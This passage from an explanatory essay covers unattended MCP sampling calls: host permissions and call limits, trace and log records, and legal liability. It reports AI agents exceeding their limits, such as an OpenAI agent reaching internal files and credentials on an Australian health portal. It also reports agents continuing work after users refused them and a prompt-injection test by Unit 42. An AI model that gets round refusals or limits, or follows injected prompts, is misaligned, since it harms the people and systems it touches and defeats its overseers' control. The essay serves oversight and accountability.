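Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions to a later prompt. Under this arrangement, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, and users had approved 133 of them when prompted. The study doesn't show that setting rules makes people careless, because the arrangements differed in several ways and Yan added participants to the rule-setting group after the initial random assignment. But with nobody present to answer, a host can only treat "ask" as "wait" or "refuse", so four-fifths of these rules would have been no help to it.

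The best arrangement for the nightly audit is probably to grant a limited permission and refuse anything outside it. Prompts could then be kept for rare and important decisions. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even when its automated checker is on.

### A limited permission for the audit

The engineering manager could grant the following permission at the developer's request. The details are invented.

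| Term | Limit | How the host applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Server and purpose | The audit server, only during calls to `audit_repository` | Checks the connection and the tool call |
| Data | Changed code and package lists from 20 named repositories | Adds no context from other servers and scans prompts for passwords and customer records |
| Model and account | One named model, on the company's audit account | Uses that model whatever the server prefers |
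| Calls | 60 a night | Counts each call before sending the prompt |
| Tokens | 1,000 per answer, and 300,000 a night for prompts and answers together | Refuses a request that would exceed either limit |
| Tools | None | Doesn't declare support for tools |
| Use of the answers | Grades in the morning report, with no automatic hold on releases | Keeps the report separate from the release system |
| Expiry | 31 January 2027, or sooner if the server's tools or terms change | Refuses every request after that |

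Even if every answer reached its limit, 240,000 tokens would be left for the prompts, an average of 4,000 each.

The ban on tools is the easiest term to enforce. Under Chafik's proposal, a client that hasn't declared support for tools must return an error if a server sends them. If the server raises its length limit to 8,000 tokens, the host should refuse the request rather than shorten the answer, since a grade with its explanation cut off halfway may be worse than no grade.

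When the host audits several repositories at once, two requests could arrive after 59 calls have taken place, and the host would count both as the 60th. It therefore has to reserve a place in the count before it runs the model. It also has to save the count in case it restarts during the night.

### Call 61

Suppose yesterday's change to `billing` was so large that the server asks the model to summarise it in two parts. `billing` then takes four calls, and the next 18 repositories take three each, for a total of 58. The last repository, `web-shop`, uses two more, so the request for its grade would be call 61.

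1. The audit server returns a provisional result that asks the model to grade `web-shop`.
2. The host checks the permission. The server, model, tools and date are all in order, but the count stands at 60.
3. The host refuses the request and saves a copy with the time and the reason. It sends nothing to the model provider, so the request costs nothing.
4. The host doesn't repeat the tool call, so the server gets no reply.
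5. The host informs its own model that `web-shop` has no grade because the run reached its limit, and blocks further calls to the audit server until the next run.
6. The morning report lists 19 grades and one repository marked "not graded: call limit reached".

Without step 5, the agent might look for another way to finish. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who had refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. In the audit, the host's model could read `web-shop` and write a grade itself. The report would then contain 20 grades that looked alike, although one came from a different method.

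Approving one more call at nine in the morning may not be enough. If the audit server's saved state has expired by then, `web-shop` has to start again and needs three calls. The developer could allow three calls for that repository on that day only. Raising the limit for every night would change the permission, so that decision should go back to the manager. The host shouldn't raise the limit itself just because the developer has granted extensions before. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than a settled preference.

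### Notice before, during and after the run

Before the first run, the manager, the developer and whoever is on call at night should receive the terms of the permission and instructions for stopping the server. They should receive another notice when a term changes and shortly before the permission expires. Customers and employees whose data might appear in prompts need information too, but the company's ordinary privacy notice is a better place for it than a message about a single run.

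Sending a message for each call during the run would bring back the problem of too many prompts. One message at the start and one for each exception should be enough. Exceptions would include a refused request, an attempt to send tools, and use above 80% of a limit, which for the call limit means the 49th call. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% of developers who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money wanted it to check with them when use exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of the others.

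These messages give notice during the run only if someone reads them while it is running. Otherwise the calls are still silent, which seems acceptable for 60 calls within a permission that a manager understood and granted. A message that may go unread isn't enough when the server tries something outside that permission, so the host has to refuse the request on its own.

After the run, the developer needs a short summary. Only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents log or audit their agents' actions. There is demand for such records, since 57.9% of those Salerno and colleagues surveyed want persistent information or logs and 45.8% want to see what the agent accessed. But 42.1% also said that they sometimes skip or cut back on reading an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The summary should therefore put exceptions first and must contain:

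- any refused requests, failures or changes since the previous run;
- the server, the permission it relied on and the name of the person who granted it;
- the number of calls for each repository;
- the model, its provider, the account, and the tokens and money used, with the limits beside them;
- the data that went to the model provider;
- what the answers led to, such as a grade or a held release;
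- what the host cannot know about the server's use of the answers;
- a link to the prompts and answers, and a button that withdraws the permission.

For the night described above, it might begin like this:

> Nineteen of the 20 repositories have grades. `web-shop` has none because the host refused the audit server's 61st request. `billing` took four calls instead of the usual three. The run used 214,000 of 300,000 tokens. The model provider received changed code from all 20 repositories. The host cannot track what the audit server's operator did with the answers.

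### Objections to permission in advance

Permission given in advance may not be informed, because nobody can read a prompt that the server hasn't written yet. It would help if the developer did a trial run of the audit during the day, read all 60 prompts and answers, and showed the manager a few typical ones before the manager decides. The expiry date and the rule about changed tools then limit how much the server's behavior can differ from what they saw.

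Approval at the time of the call isn't necessarily better informed than approval in advance. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of coding agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do (some cases had both problems). For example, approving `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code is inside that script. The objection to advance approval is stronger when prompts vary unpredictably. If a server summarised customers' emails instead of code changes, a trial run would reveal little about what later prompts might contain.

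Harmful content can also stay within every limit. An instruction like the one in Unit 42's tests, which made a coding assistant talk like a pirate, needs only one call and a few dozen tokens. The limits cap how much the server can use, and the ban on tools stops the model from acting during the sampling call, but neither shows what a prompt or answer contains.

An automated checker could read the text of each sampling request, but existing checkers are not built for this and make mistakes. Anthropic's checker missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If a checker flags a request at night, the host should refuse it rather than save it for quick approval in the morning. In one group in Yan's study, a model flagged all seven unrequested actions, and participants still approved them 46% of the time.

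The developer can also read a random sample of the prompts. Suppose the server puts harmful text into one of its 60 prompts each night and the developer reads three of the 60 every morning. The chance of picking the harmful one is 5% each morning and about 64% over 20 mornings (1 − 0.95²⁰). If every prompt contained harmful text, the developer would see it on the first day. These figures assume that the developer recognises the harmful text. A single prompt that leaks a password would also do its damage long before the developer found it.

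Refusal by default has a practical drawback. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that when an agent asks about every command, a user can't start a large task and walk away. Users then look for ways around the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two: a sandbox that takes work to configure and a setting that turns off all the prompts. If a company makes refusal too frequent, its developers could easily end up switching off the checks.

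Under the proposed arrangement, though, the host refuses only requests that no permission covers. The audit still runs every night, and on the bad night the company loses one grade out of 20. A new server would get no answers until someone had tested it and granted it a permission, which might take a day. The limit of 60 was also too tight, because it left no room for a large change in a single repository. With a limit of 66, ten per cent above the usual number, `web-shop` would have received its grade before three in the morning.

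## Records that link a model call to the server that asked for it

The morning report is enough when the audit goes well, but when something goes wrong, someone has to work out what happened overnight from whatever records exist, perhaps weeks later. Suppose the host's scan for personal data on 3 November missed the 50 customer records that somebody had copied into a test file in `billing`. In December, a customer asks whether an AI provider ever received their details. The company's investigator has to find out whether a model call contained them, which server wrote the prompt, which provider received it, who had allowed the call and what happened next.

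### Where the usual records fall short

The provider's bill covers every call but identifies only the account, not the server. When the host answers a sampling request, it sends the provider an ordinary model request on the company's account, which doesn't have to show that an MCP server wrote the prompt. The company could separate usage by server by giving the host a different key for each server's requests, but that still wouldn't connect a call to a repository or a permission.

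The chat history may contain only the tool call for `billing` and the line "grade B, two warnings". If the developer ran the host without saving the session, those are lost too.

The audit server's operator may have kept the prompts, but the operator is the party whose conduct is in question. Even an honest operator's log is incomplete. It shows the prompt the server requested, which may differ from what the host sent to the model, but not which provider the host used or who at the company had agreed.

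Only the host handles the server's request, the model call and the answer, so the host has to keep the record that links them. Hosts often don't keep one. According to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance that the US National Security Agency released in May, many MCP implementations log nothing or only minimal operating data.

### What the NSA asks for

The NSA recommends that organisations log every tool call and model call, with the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash of the result. The log should let a reader follow a sequence of actions across sessions and help detect repeated or malformed requests and failed authorisations. The agency also recommends sending these records to the organisation's existing security monitoring system, where staff can look for unexpected tool calls or odd message flows.

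The guidance doesn't mention sampling, but its advice on logging applies because a sampling call is a model call. The "exact parameters" of a sampling call include the whole prompt, so following the advice literally would take a lot of storage.

The NSA's discussion of approvals mostly describes problems, and none of the nine headings for its recommendations is about approval. Some implementations have no way to codify an approval. A server that a user already trusts can often change what it does or which data it reads without a new approval, and the user may never hear of the change. A note that the manager approved the audit server is therefore of limited use unless it also identifies the version that the manager approved.

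### Trace context in MCP messages

A trace is a record of the steps in one run, showing which step caused which. Each step, or span, has an ID, a start and end time, and the ID of its parent span. When one program calls another, it has to send the trace ID and its current span ID with the message, or the second program will start an unrelated trace. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, defines a field called `traceparent` that holds both IDs.

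SEP-414, which Adrian Cole proposed in April 2025, sets out where this field goes in a Model Context Protocol (MCP) message, but doesn't require anyone to send a trace. The protocol reserves three names in `_meta`, which holds information about the message: `traceparent`, `tracestate` for data specific to one tracing product, and `baggage` for other labels. The C# library and some other programs already used these names. The proposal documented them so that no library would choose a variant such as `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, which would break the link between programs.

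In the audit, the client would put a `traceparent` in its `tools/call` message for `billing`, and the server would record its own work under the same trace number. When both sides use the Python library, the numbers are passed automatically, according to Model Context Protocol's *OpenTelemetry*, a page of that library's manual. But Kludex (2026), who proposed the tracing code, explains that the library records spans only when the user configures tracing software to collect them. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the Ruby library passes the three fields through and leaves the rest to the developer.

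Sampling is harder to trace under the July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol because a sampling request is no longer a separate request and now arrives inside the result of a tool call. Kludex describes tracing with one span for each request that a client sends and one for each request that a server handles. This tracing would probably show four `tools/call` spans for `billing` but none for the three model calls between them. The host's developer has to create those three spans and a parent span to show that the four tool calls were one piece of work. A session number could once have helped to group them, but the same revision removed sessions.

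The server's spans normally go to its operator's own storage. Langfuse, which sells tracing software, notes that client and server produce separate traces unless the client passes the trace context along. With a shared trace number, the company and the operator can at least match their records after an incident, if the operator cooperates. When a server makes model calls on its own account, the company could see them in a trace only with that cooperation.

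### Standard names for the fields

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for traces and other operating records. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists what a span for a model call can contain. The operation and the provider are required. The recommended fields include the model that answered, the number of tokens in the prompt and in the answer, the limit on the answer's length, and the provider's ID for the response. Tracing code should leave out the prompts and answers themselves unless the user opts in.

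An investigator could learn a good deal about the model call from these fields, but not who asked for it. In this kind of span, `server.address` is the address of the model provider, not the MCP server. For MCP messages, OpenTelemetry's *MCP* lists four fields: the method, the protocol version, the address of a resource and the session number. The method can be `sampling/createMessage`, so the format can represent a sampling request. None of the four fields holds the server's name or an approval, so a company would have to add those itself.

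OpenTelemetry also uses the word "sampling", but with an unrelated meaning: deciding which traces to keep. Companies with a lot of traffic often keep only a fraction. If the company keeps one trace in ten, chosen at random, there is a 90% chance that it did not keep the trace for 3 November. Companies that sample this way need to make an exception and keep every trace that contains a server-requested call.

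The names may also change. OpenTelemetry moved its AI and MCP conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that, as of 21 August, they were still marked as in development and had no official release. Wang advises companies to use the conventions but keep track of which version they have adopted.

### Names that servers give themselves

Since the July revision, MCP servers should identify themselves in the `_meta` of every result, and clients should do the same in every request. A server that follows this rule therefore sends its name and version with each sampling prompt. Both rules are recommendations (SHOULD), so either side can leave out its name. However, servers must answer a separate message, `server/discover`, with their identity.

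A name in a message also doesn't prove who sent it. Zuplo, which makes software for managing such connections, points out in its glossary that nobody verifies these names and that programs shouldn't base security decisions on them. An outside program could call itself "repo-audit 2.3" as easily as the real audit server does. The host should therefore record the address it connected to and the entry in its own settings, along with the name the server gave. Signed messages, which the NSA recommends, would give stronger evidence but would require an addition to the protocol.

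### The end of MCP's own logging

MCP has a logging feature that lets a server send log messages to the client. The maintainers deprecated it, along with sampling, in July 2026. It still works for now, but a server may now send log messages about a request only if the client asked for them in that request, so a host gets none by default.

Model Context Protocol names two replacements. A server that runs on the user's own machine can write to `stderr`, the standard channel for program errors, and the host can save that text because it started the program. Other servers can use OpenTelemetry. According to the Python manual, "Nothing in-protocol replaces it." Under the new arrangement, the operator of a remote audit server can keep excellent logs without the company receiving any of them.

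The loss matters little for this investigation because the server wrote those messages and controlled what they included, so they were never independent evidence of what it had requested from the model. They were more useful for finding ordinary faults, such as a repository the server couldn't read.

### A record for one call

The host could save the following record for the first sampling call of the night, in which the audit server asked for a summary of the changed code in `billing`. The details are invented. The last column gives the question that a reader could not answer from the record if only that field were missing.

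| Field | Value | Question lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run | `audit-2026-11-03`, started by the 02:00 schedule | Did this happen in the nightly audit or in someone's test? |
| Parent tool call | `audit_repository` for `billing`, first of four messages, trace `7c1e…` | Which repository did the data come from? |
| Server | The audit server's address in the host's settings; name given: "repo-audit 2.3" | Who asked for the call? |
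| Prompt digest | SHA-256, `9f2c…` | Is a copy that turns up later the text the model received? |
| Model | Model name, provider and response number | Which company received the data? |
| Tokens | 3,910 in the prompt, 240 in the answer | Did the call stay within the limits? |
| Permission | Permission 7, from the engineering manager; call 1 of 60; no review by a person | Had anyone allowed this? |
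| Action that followed | Summary returned to the server at 02:01; "grade B, two warnings" received at 02:02 | What happened after the model answered? |

Some of these gaps are easy to fill from other sources. The company could use the response number to ask the provider for the token count, and the time of the call would usually identify the run.

A missing server field is a more serious problem. The tool's name suggests the audit server, but two servers can offer tools with the same name, and the NSA lists confusion between such tools among real-world security problems. Recording the parent tool call matters most when the host audits all 20 repositories at once, because the times overlap and can't be used to tell which model call belonged to `billing`.

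Nobody outside the company can reconstruct a missing permission field, because a sampling result doesn't show whether a person approved it. Without that field, a call that the manager allowed looks the same as one made without permission. The last field shows only that the grade came after the summary, not that the server used the summary to reach the grade.

The prompt digest is a short code that a standard calculation produces from the prompt's text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a different one. To answer the customer, the investigator could ask the operator for its copy of the prompt and calculate that copy's digest. If the two digests match, the copy is what the model received, and the investigator can search it for the customer's name. If they don't match, the operator may have altered the copy, or the host may have changed the prompt before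 sending it. A second recorded digest, of the prompt as it arrived from the server, would show which of these happened.

OpenTelemetry's span describes a call to a model, so a request that the host refuses, such as call 61, produces no such span. The host has to record the refusal itself, with the server, the digest and the reason.

A missing record also doesn't prove that no call took place. With the tracing code that Kludex describes, calls go ahead even if nobody has configured anything to record them. That default suits a tool for finding slow requests, but not a record meant to prove what a server did. For the audit, the host could write the first part of the record before it contacts the provider and refuse the request if the write fails. A full disk would then leave the company without that night's grades, which seems acceptable because the job can run again the next day.

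### What it costs to keep the prompts

Saving every prompt would answer the customer's question directly. It would also take little storage, since the nightly limit of 300,000 tokens comes to 1.2 megabytes of text at about four characters per token. But the log would then contain copies of the changed code from 20 repositories, any passwords that the host's scan missed, and the 50 customer records. A thief who got into the log could steal that code without breaking into the repositories.

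Companies can start collecting such text without meaning to. *opentelemetry-instrumentation-mcp 0.60.0* (George, 2026) documents a tracing add-on for the Python library. The add-on records prompts and answers by default, which is the opposite of what OpenTelemetry recommends. The stated reason is that this makes problems easier to find. If the company also sends its traces to an outside tracing service, another firm then has a copy of the code.

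The NSA's request for exact parameters conflicts with OpenTelemetry's default of leaving prompts out. For production systems, OpenTelemetry suggests keeping the text in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference to it in the trace, which mostly resolves the conflict. The short record can then go to the security monitoring system, where many people may read it, while perhaps two members of the security team can open the prompts. The store should log each time they do.

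Digests reduce the risk less than they appear to. Nobody can reconstruct a long prompt from its digest, but anyone who has the digest can test a guess against it. If an answer is just a single grade, they can find it by trying every possible grade. The host can prevent this by including a secret key in the calculation, but the company must then keep the key for as long as it wants to check copies.

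Saved prompts also remain dangerous to other models. If the audit server had hidden an instruction in a prompt, an AI assistant summarising the night's log for the investigator would read that instruction too. The investigator should use a model without tools for the summary, or personally read the suspicious entries.

The hardest choice is how long to keep the text. Suppose the company deletes prompts after 30 days and keeps the short records for a year, unless a law requires longer. The prompt from 3 November is deleted on 3 December, and the customer writes on 10 December. The investigator can still show that the audit server asked for the call, which provider received it and who had allowed it. To find out whether the prompt contained the customer's name, they would have to get the operator's copy and check it against the digest, or rebuild the prompt character for character from the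 repository's history. Keeping the text for a year would have made this easy, but it would also have meant holding all 50 customers' details in one more place for that time. For the audit, 30 days is probably enough, because the repositories preserve the code anyway. The choice would be harder for a server that summarised customers' emails, because the company might have no other copy of what the model had read.

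## Legal responsibility for actions nobody reviewed

With good records, an investigator can show which server requested a model call and who had allowed it. Deciding who pays for the damage is harder, because everyone involved in the nightly audit might truthfully say they didn't know the call was happening. Not knowing is rarely a defence by itself in civil law. It matters somewhat in a negligence claim, where the court considers what a reasonable person would have foreseen, and more in criminal law, where prosecutors often have to prove intent or knowledge.

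### Contracts that programs make

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model law that every US state except New York has adopted in some version. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without an individual's review. This definition fits a host program that runs unattended.

Section 14 covers contracts that such programs make. Under Minnesota's version, *325L.14 Automated Transactions* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes), two electronic agents can form a contract even when nobody knew what the agents were doing or read the resulting terms. *44-7014. Automated transaction contracts* (Arizona Legislature) has almost the same wording. A company therefore can't escape a contract merely by showing that none of its staff knew about it.

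However, section 14 provides only that programs *may* form a contract. Ordinary contract law still determines whether there was a valid agreement and what its terms are. The section has a separate rule for a person who deals with a program, which covers actions that the person is free to refuse and knows, or has reason to know, will complete the deal. The section does not require such knowledge when both sides are programs.

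Most sampling calls don't create a new contract, because the company already has one with its model provider. But suppose the audit server's operator sells a deeper scan for $400, and the server sends a sampling request about whether to buy it for `billing`. The user's model returns "yes", and the operator bills the company. Under section 14 of UETA, the company can't refuse to pay just because nobody read the answer. It could argue that the manager had authorised only grades, or that the seller wrote the prompt that produced the acceptance. Section 9, on attribution, binds a person to a record if it was that person's act. It is debatable whether the output of the company's model, produced in response to the seller's prompt, is the company's act.

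### California's limit on blaming the AI

Under a more recent California law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The law, Assembly Bill 316, was enacted on 13 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025) and took effect in January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code.

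AB 316 removes one defence but doesn't make anyone liable. The injured person still has to prove a claim, for instance under the general rule that people are responsible for harm they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill, which the California Legislature summarises in its analysis of the bill. The defendant can still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The bill's author calls it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). Mondaq's legal commentary, *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense*, calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which seems closer to the text.

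AB 316 therefore prevents the company from arguing that the model acted by itself. The company could still argue that it had no reason to expect an outside server to use its model, because the law leaves room for arguments about foreseeability. The strength of that argument would depend on what the company could have found out. It would be weak if the server's manual described the calls, and stronger if the host answered them by default and its makers never documented the feature.

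US courts have long been unsympathetic to defendants who could easily have found out about a danger. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs without working radios lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts had predicted. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court still held these owners liable, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A company is in a similar position if its host can log sampling requests but nobody turns the log on or reads it. If the host has no such log, the company has a better excuse, although it also chose the host.

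AB 316 may not cover everyone in the audit. The company used the model, and the model provider developed it. The server author arguably used it too, by writing prompts for it. The client maker is the hardest to classify. Its program only carried the prompt, but a court might treat the whole host program as an AI system.

### Logs and oversight under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, some companies must take precautions before anything goes wrong. Three of its articles are relevant to unattended runs:

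- Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it.
- Article 26 covers deployers, meaning organisations that use a high-risk system in their work. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system. They must also keep its automatic logs for at least six months, as far as those logs are under their control.

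None of these articles requires a person to approve every action. Under Article 14, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it, so a high-risk system could run at night if someone had the means to notice a problem and stop the system. A silent call in such a system could therefore be lawful.

The three articles apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The second covers AI in products already subject to EU safety legislation, such as medical devices and machinery. A nightly check of source code doesn't normally fall into either group. It could if the company used the grades to assess the developers who wrote the code, because Annex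 III covers AI that evaluates workers' performance. The company might then also take on a provider's duties, because under Article 25 these can pass to whoever changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

These duties don't apply yet because the EU postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include all three articles. For Annex III systems, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a date also given in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. For AI in regulated products, it moved to 2 August 2028.

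MCP's maintainers could remove sampling from the protocol four months before the first of those dates. If server developers have switched to direct calls by then, the prompts and answers would be in the server operator's logs. Article 26 requires deployers to keep only the logs "under their control", so a company that uses grades to assess its staff would have to keep its own host's logs for six months, but not the server operator's.

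### Liability without fault

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. EU countries had until that date to write it into national law. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive. The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that people use over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

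An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A manufacturer that didn't know about a defect is still liable. The closest defence to "nobody knew" is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence doesn't depend on whether the company read its logs, and countries may limit it.

Poor records can also count against a defendant. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption. A server operator who refuses to hand over prompts would therefore risk having its product presumed defective.

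The directive covers a limited range of harm, though. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. The directive could apply if a wrong change to a photo app deleted a customer's family pictures, but it wouldn't cover a business customer that lost money because of a billing error.

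### A wrong change to `billing`

Suppose the company lets the host's agent make small fixes that the audit suggests, and releases the new code on Fridays if the automatic tests pass. This is looser than the permission described earlier, which allowed the answers only in the morning report. One night, the audit server asks the model for likely security problems in `billing`. The model wrongly identifies a function that blocks duplicate payments as a security flaw. The server suggests removing the function, and the agent deletes it.

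On Friday, the new version charges a bakery in California $4,800 twice. The second charge overdraws its account, so the bakery can't pay a supplier and loses an order worth $2,000. The details are invented, and the allocation below assumes US law applies.

The bakery's contract is with the company, so the company has to refund the second $4,800, whether a person, a program or an outside server caused the error. It is less certain that the company owes the $2,000, because that depends on whether the loss was foreseeable and whether the contract excludes indirect losses. The company was also arguably careless to let an agent delete payment code without anyone reviewing the change before release.

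The server author wrote the prompt and passed on the answer without checking it. If the prompt told the model to find at least one problem in every repository, the author shares the blame, since that instruction makes false findings more likely. But the bakery has no contract with the author, and US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when the parties have no contract or other special relationship. The company has a better chance of claiming if it has a contract with the author that doesn't limit liability to something like one month's fee.

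The client maker decided whether anyone could see the request, though it didn't produce the wrong finding. If its program answered automatically and offered no way to turn this off, the company could cite MCP's recommendation of human approval as evidence of what a careful maker does. The recommendation is only a SHOULD, so ignoring it isn't automatically negligent. The company would also have to show that a reviewer would have noticed the mistake, which is doubtful for one of 60 answers in the middle of the night. If the client is open source, its licence probably disclaims liability.

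The model provider supplied the system that made the mistake. AB 316 bars it from arguing that the model acted autonomously, but it can still argue that language models are known to make errors, that it told customers in its terms to check the output, and that the company released the code without checking it. Unless the model had some unusual fault, the provider probably has the smallest share of responsibility.

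### The same change after a direct call

Now suppose the audit server calls a model provider with its own key and gets the same wrong answer. The company still owes the bakery a refund, because their contract hasn't changed and the company's agent still deleted the function. The differences are mainly in the company's claims against the others.

The server author now bears a larger share of the responsibility, because they chose the model as well as the prompt and were the only one who could check the answer before it reached the host. The client maker bears little, because its program handled an ordinary tool call and its result. The server's operator is now the model provider's customer, so the company has no contract under which to claim against the provider.

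| Party | Call through the client | Direct call by a remote server | Settled or argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow operator (the company) | Owes the refund; chose the model and released the change | Owes the refund; released the change | The refund is settled; the lost order and any negligence are argument |
| Server author | Wrote the prompt and passed on the answer | Also chose the model and could have checked the answer | Argument, unless a contract covers it |
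| Client maker | Decided whether anyone saw the request | Carried a tool call and its result | Argument |
| Model provider | Supplied the model to the company | Supplied the model to the server's operator | Argument, though its terms of service may decide most of it |

The company's claim against the server author is stronger after a direct call but harder to prove. With sampling, the host could have saved the prompt that told the model to find a problem in every repository. With a direct call, the company has to get that prompt from the server's operator, either under a contractual right to see the logs or through the courts. If the server runs on the company's own machine with the company's key, the company also has a contract with the provider.

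### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

An Australian case shows what can happen when the responsible company finds out late. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the incident in the company's internal training and evaluation. No outside server had asked to use its model, so this was not a case of sampling.

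According to *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (News, 2026), OpenAI had asked an experimental model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model had trouble finding the figures and went beyond the public pages, examining source code and accessing internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

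The table uses the dates in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government e-mails and text messages. The table also adds the public announcement and the hearing.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
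| 11 September | Agency staff see the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, makes the incident public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

OpenAI found the incident only because it reviewed billions of old training and evaluation runs after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It then took four weeks to notify the agency, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It sent the notification to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public.

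The agency hadn't noticed the intrusion either. When Albanese announced it, he said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed it (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). At the October hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also said OpenAI should have notified those affected sooner, even with partial information.

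However, early notices based on partial information can be wrong. OpenAI said in its September e-mail that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September. Ten days later, OpenAI's public account listed credentials among the things the model had accessed. Such errors are a reason to correct early notices promptly rather than to delay them.

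Late discovery is also expensive. OpenAI said in October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. The company with the nightly audit has far less data to search, but it too would find an incident only if it had kept the records and someone had a reason to look.

### What Australia decided afterwards

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. One recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A company could commit this offence if an AI model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be an argument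 "that someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published recommendations create no duty to report incidents and give no start date for one. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027. For now, AI companies decide for themselves whether to report such a breach. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this to parliament. Both said they would welcome a legal requirement.

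It remains unclear whether OpenAI broke the law. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a reposted news report, states that the agent broke no current law. It also states that the Australian Federal Police had not started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. If so, the lack of an investigation doesn't show that the police had cleared the company. Albanese didn't answer directly when journalists asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law. The government has not published the full review.

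### The case for holding operators responsible

Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) covers the demand that OpenAI be held responsible for its agent's actions and the difficulty of proving intent or knowledge when an agent acts. The same disagreement arises over the nightly audit, where the company is the workflow operator, although nobody there has been accused of a crime.

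The company chose the audit server, set the schedule and benefits from the work. It decides whether an answer only appears in a report or can change code, and it can stop the run at any time. Its customers may not know that the audit exists. If ignorance excused the company, keeping no logs would also be legally safer than keeping good ones. A rule based on reasonable steps, like Australia's proposed offence, avoids this problem because a company can be at fault for failing to look.

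Operators can reasonably object that they can't control calls they can't see. goose's guide described no way to refuse sampling requests, and direct calls bypass the host. A small company that uses a free server can't demand changes to its code. If the company has to pay for everything the server does, it may stop using the server, but the server's author still has no reason to write better prompts.

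The reply doesn't work for the bakery's loss, though. The model call may have been hidden, but the company's agent deleted the function in the company's repository, where anyone could have read the change before Friday. Even without knowing that a model had suggested the change, the company could have seen that it removed the protection against duplicate payments.

The reply is much stronger when the harm happens inside the hidden call. Suppose the audit server sends the `billing` code to a model provider the company has never heard of, and that provider leaks it. The company could have asked beforehand where its code would go. But if the server's operator gave a false answer, or changed providers later without telling anyone, the operator should bear the loss.

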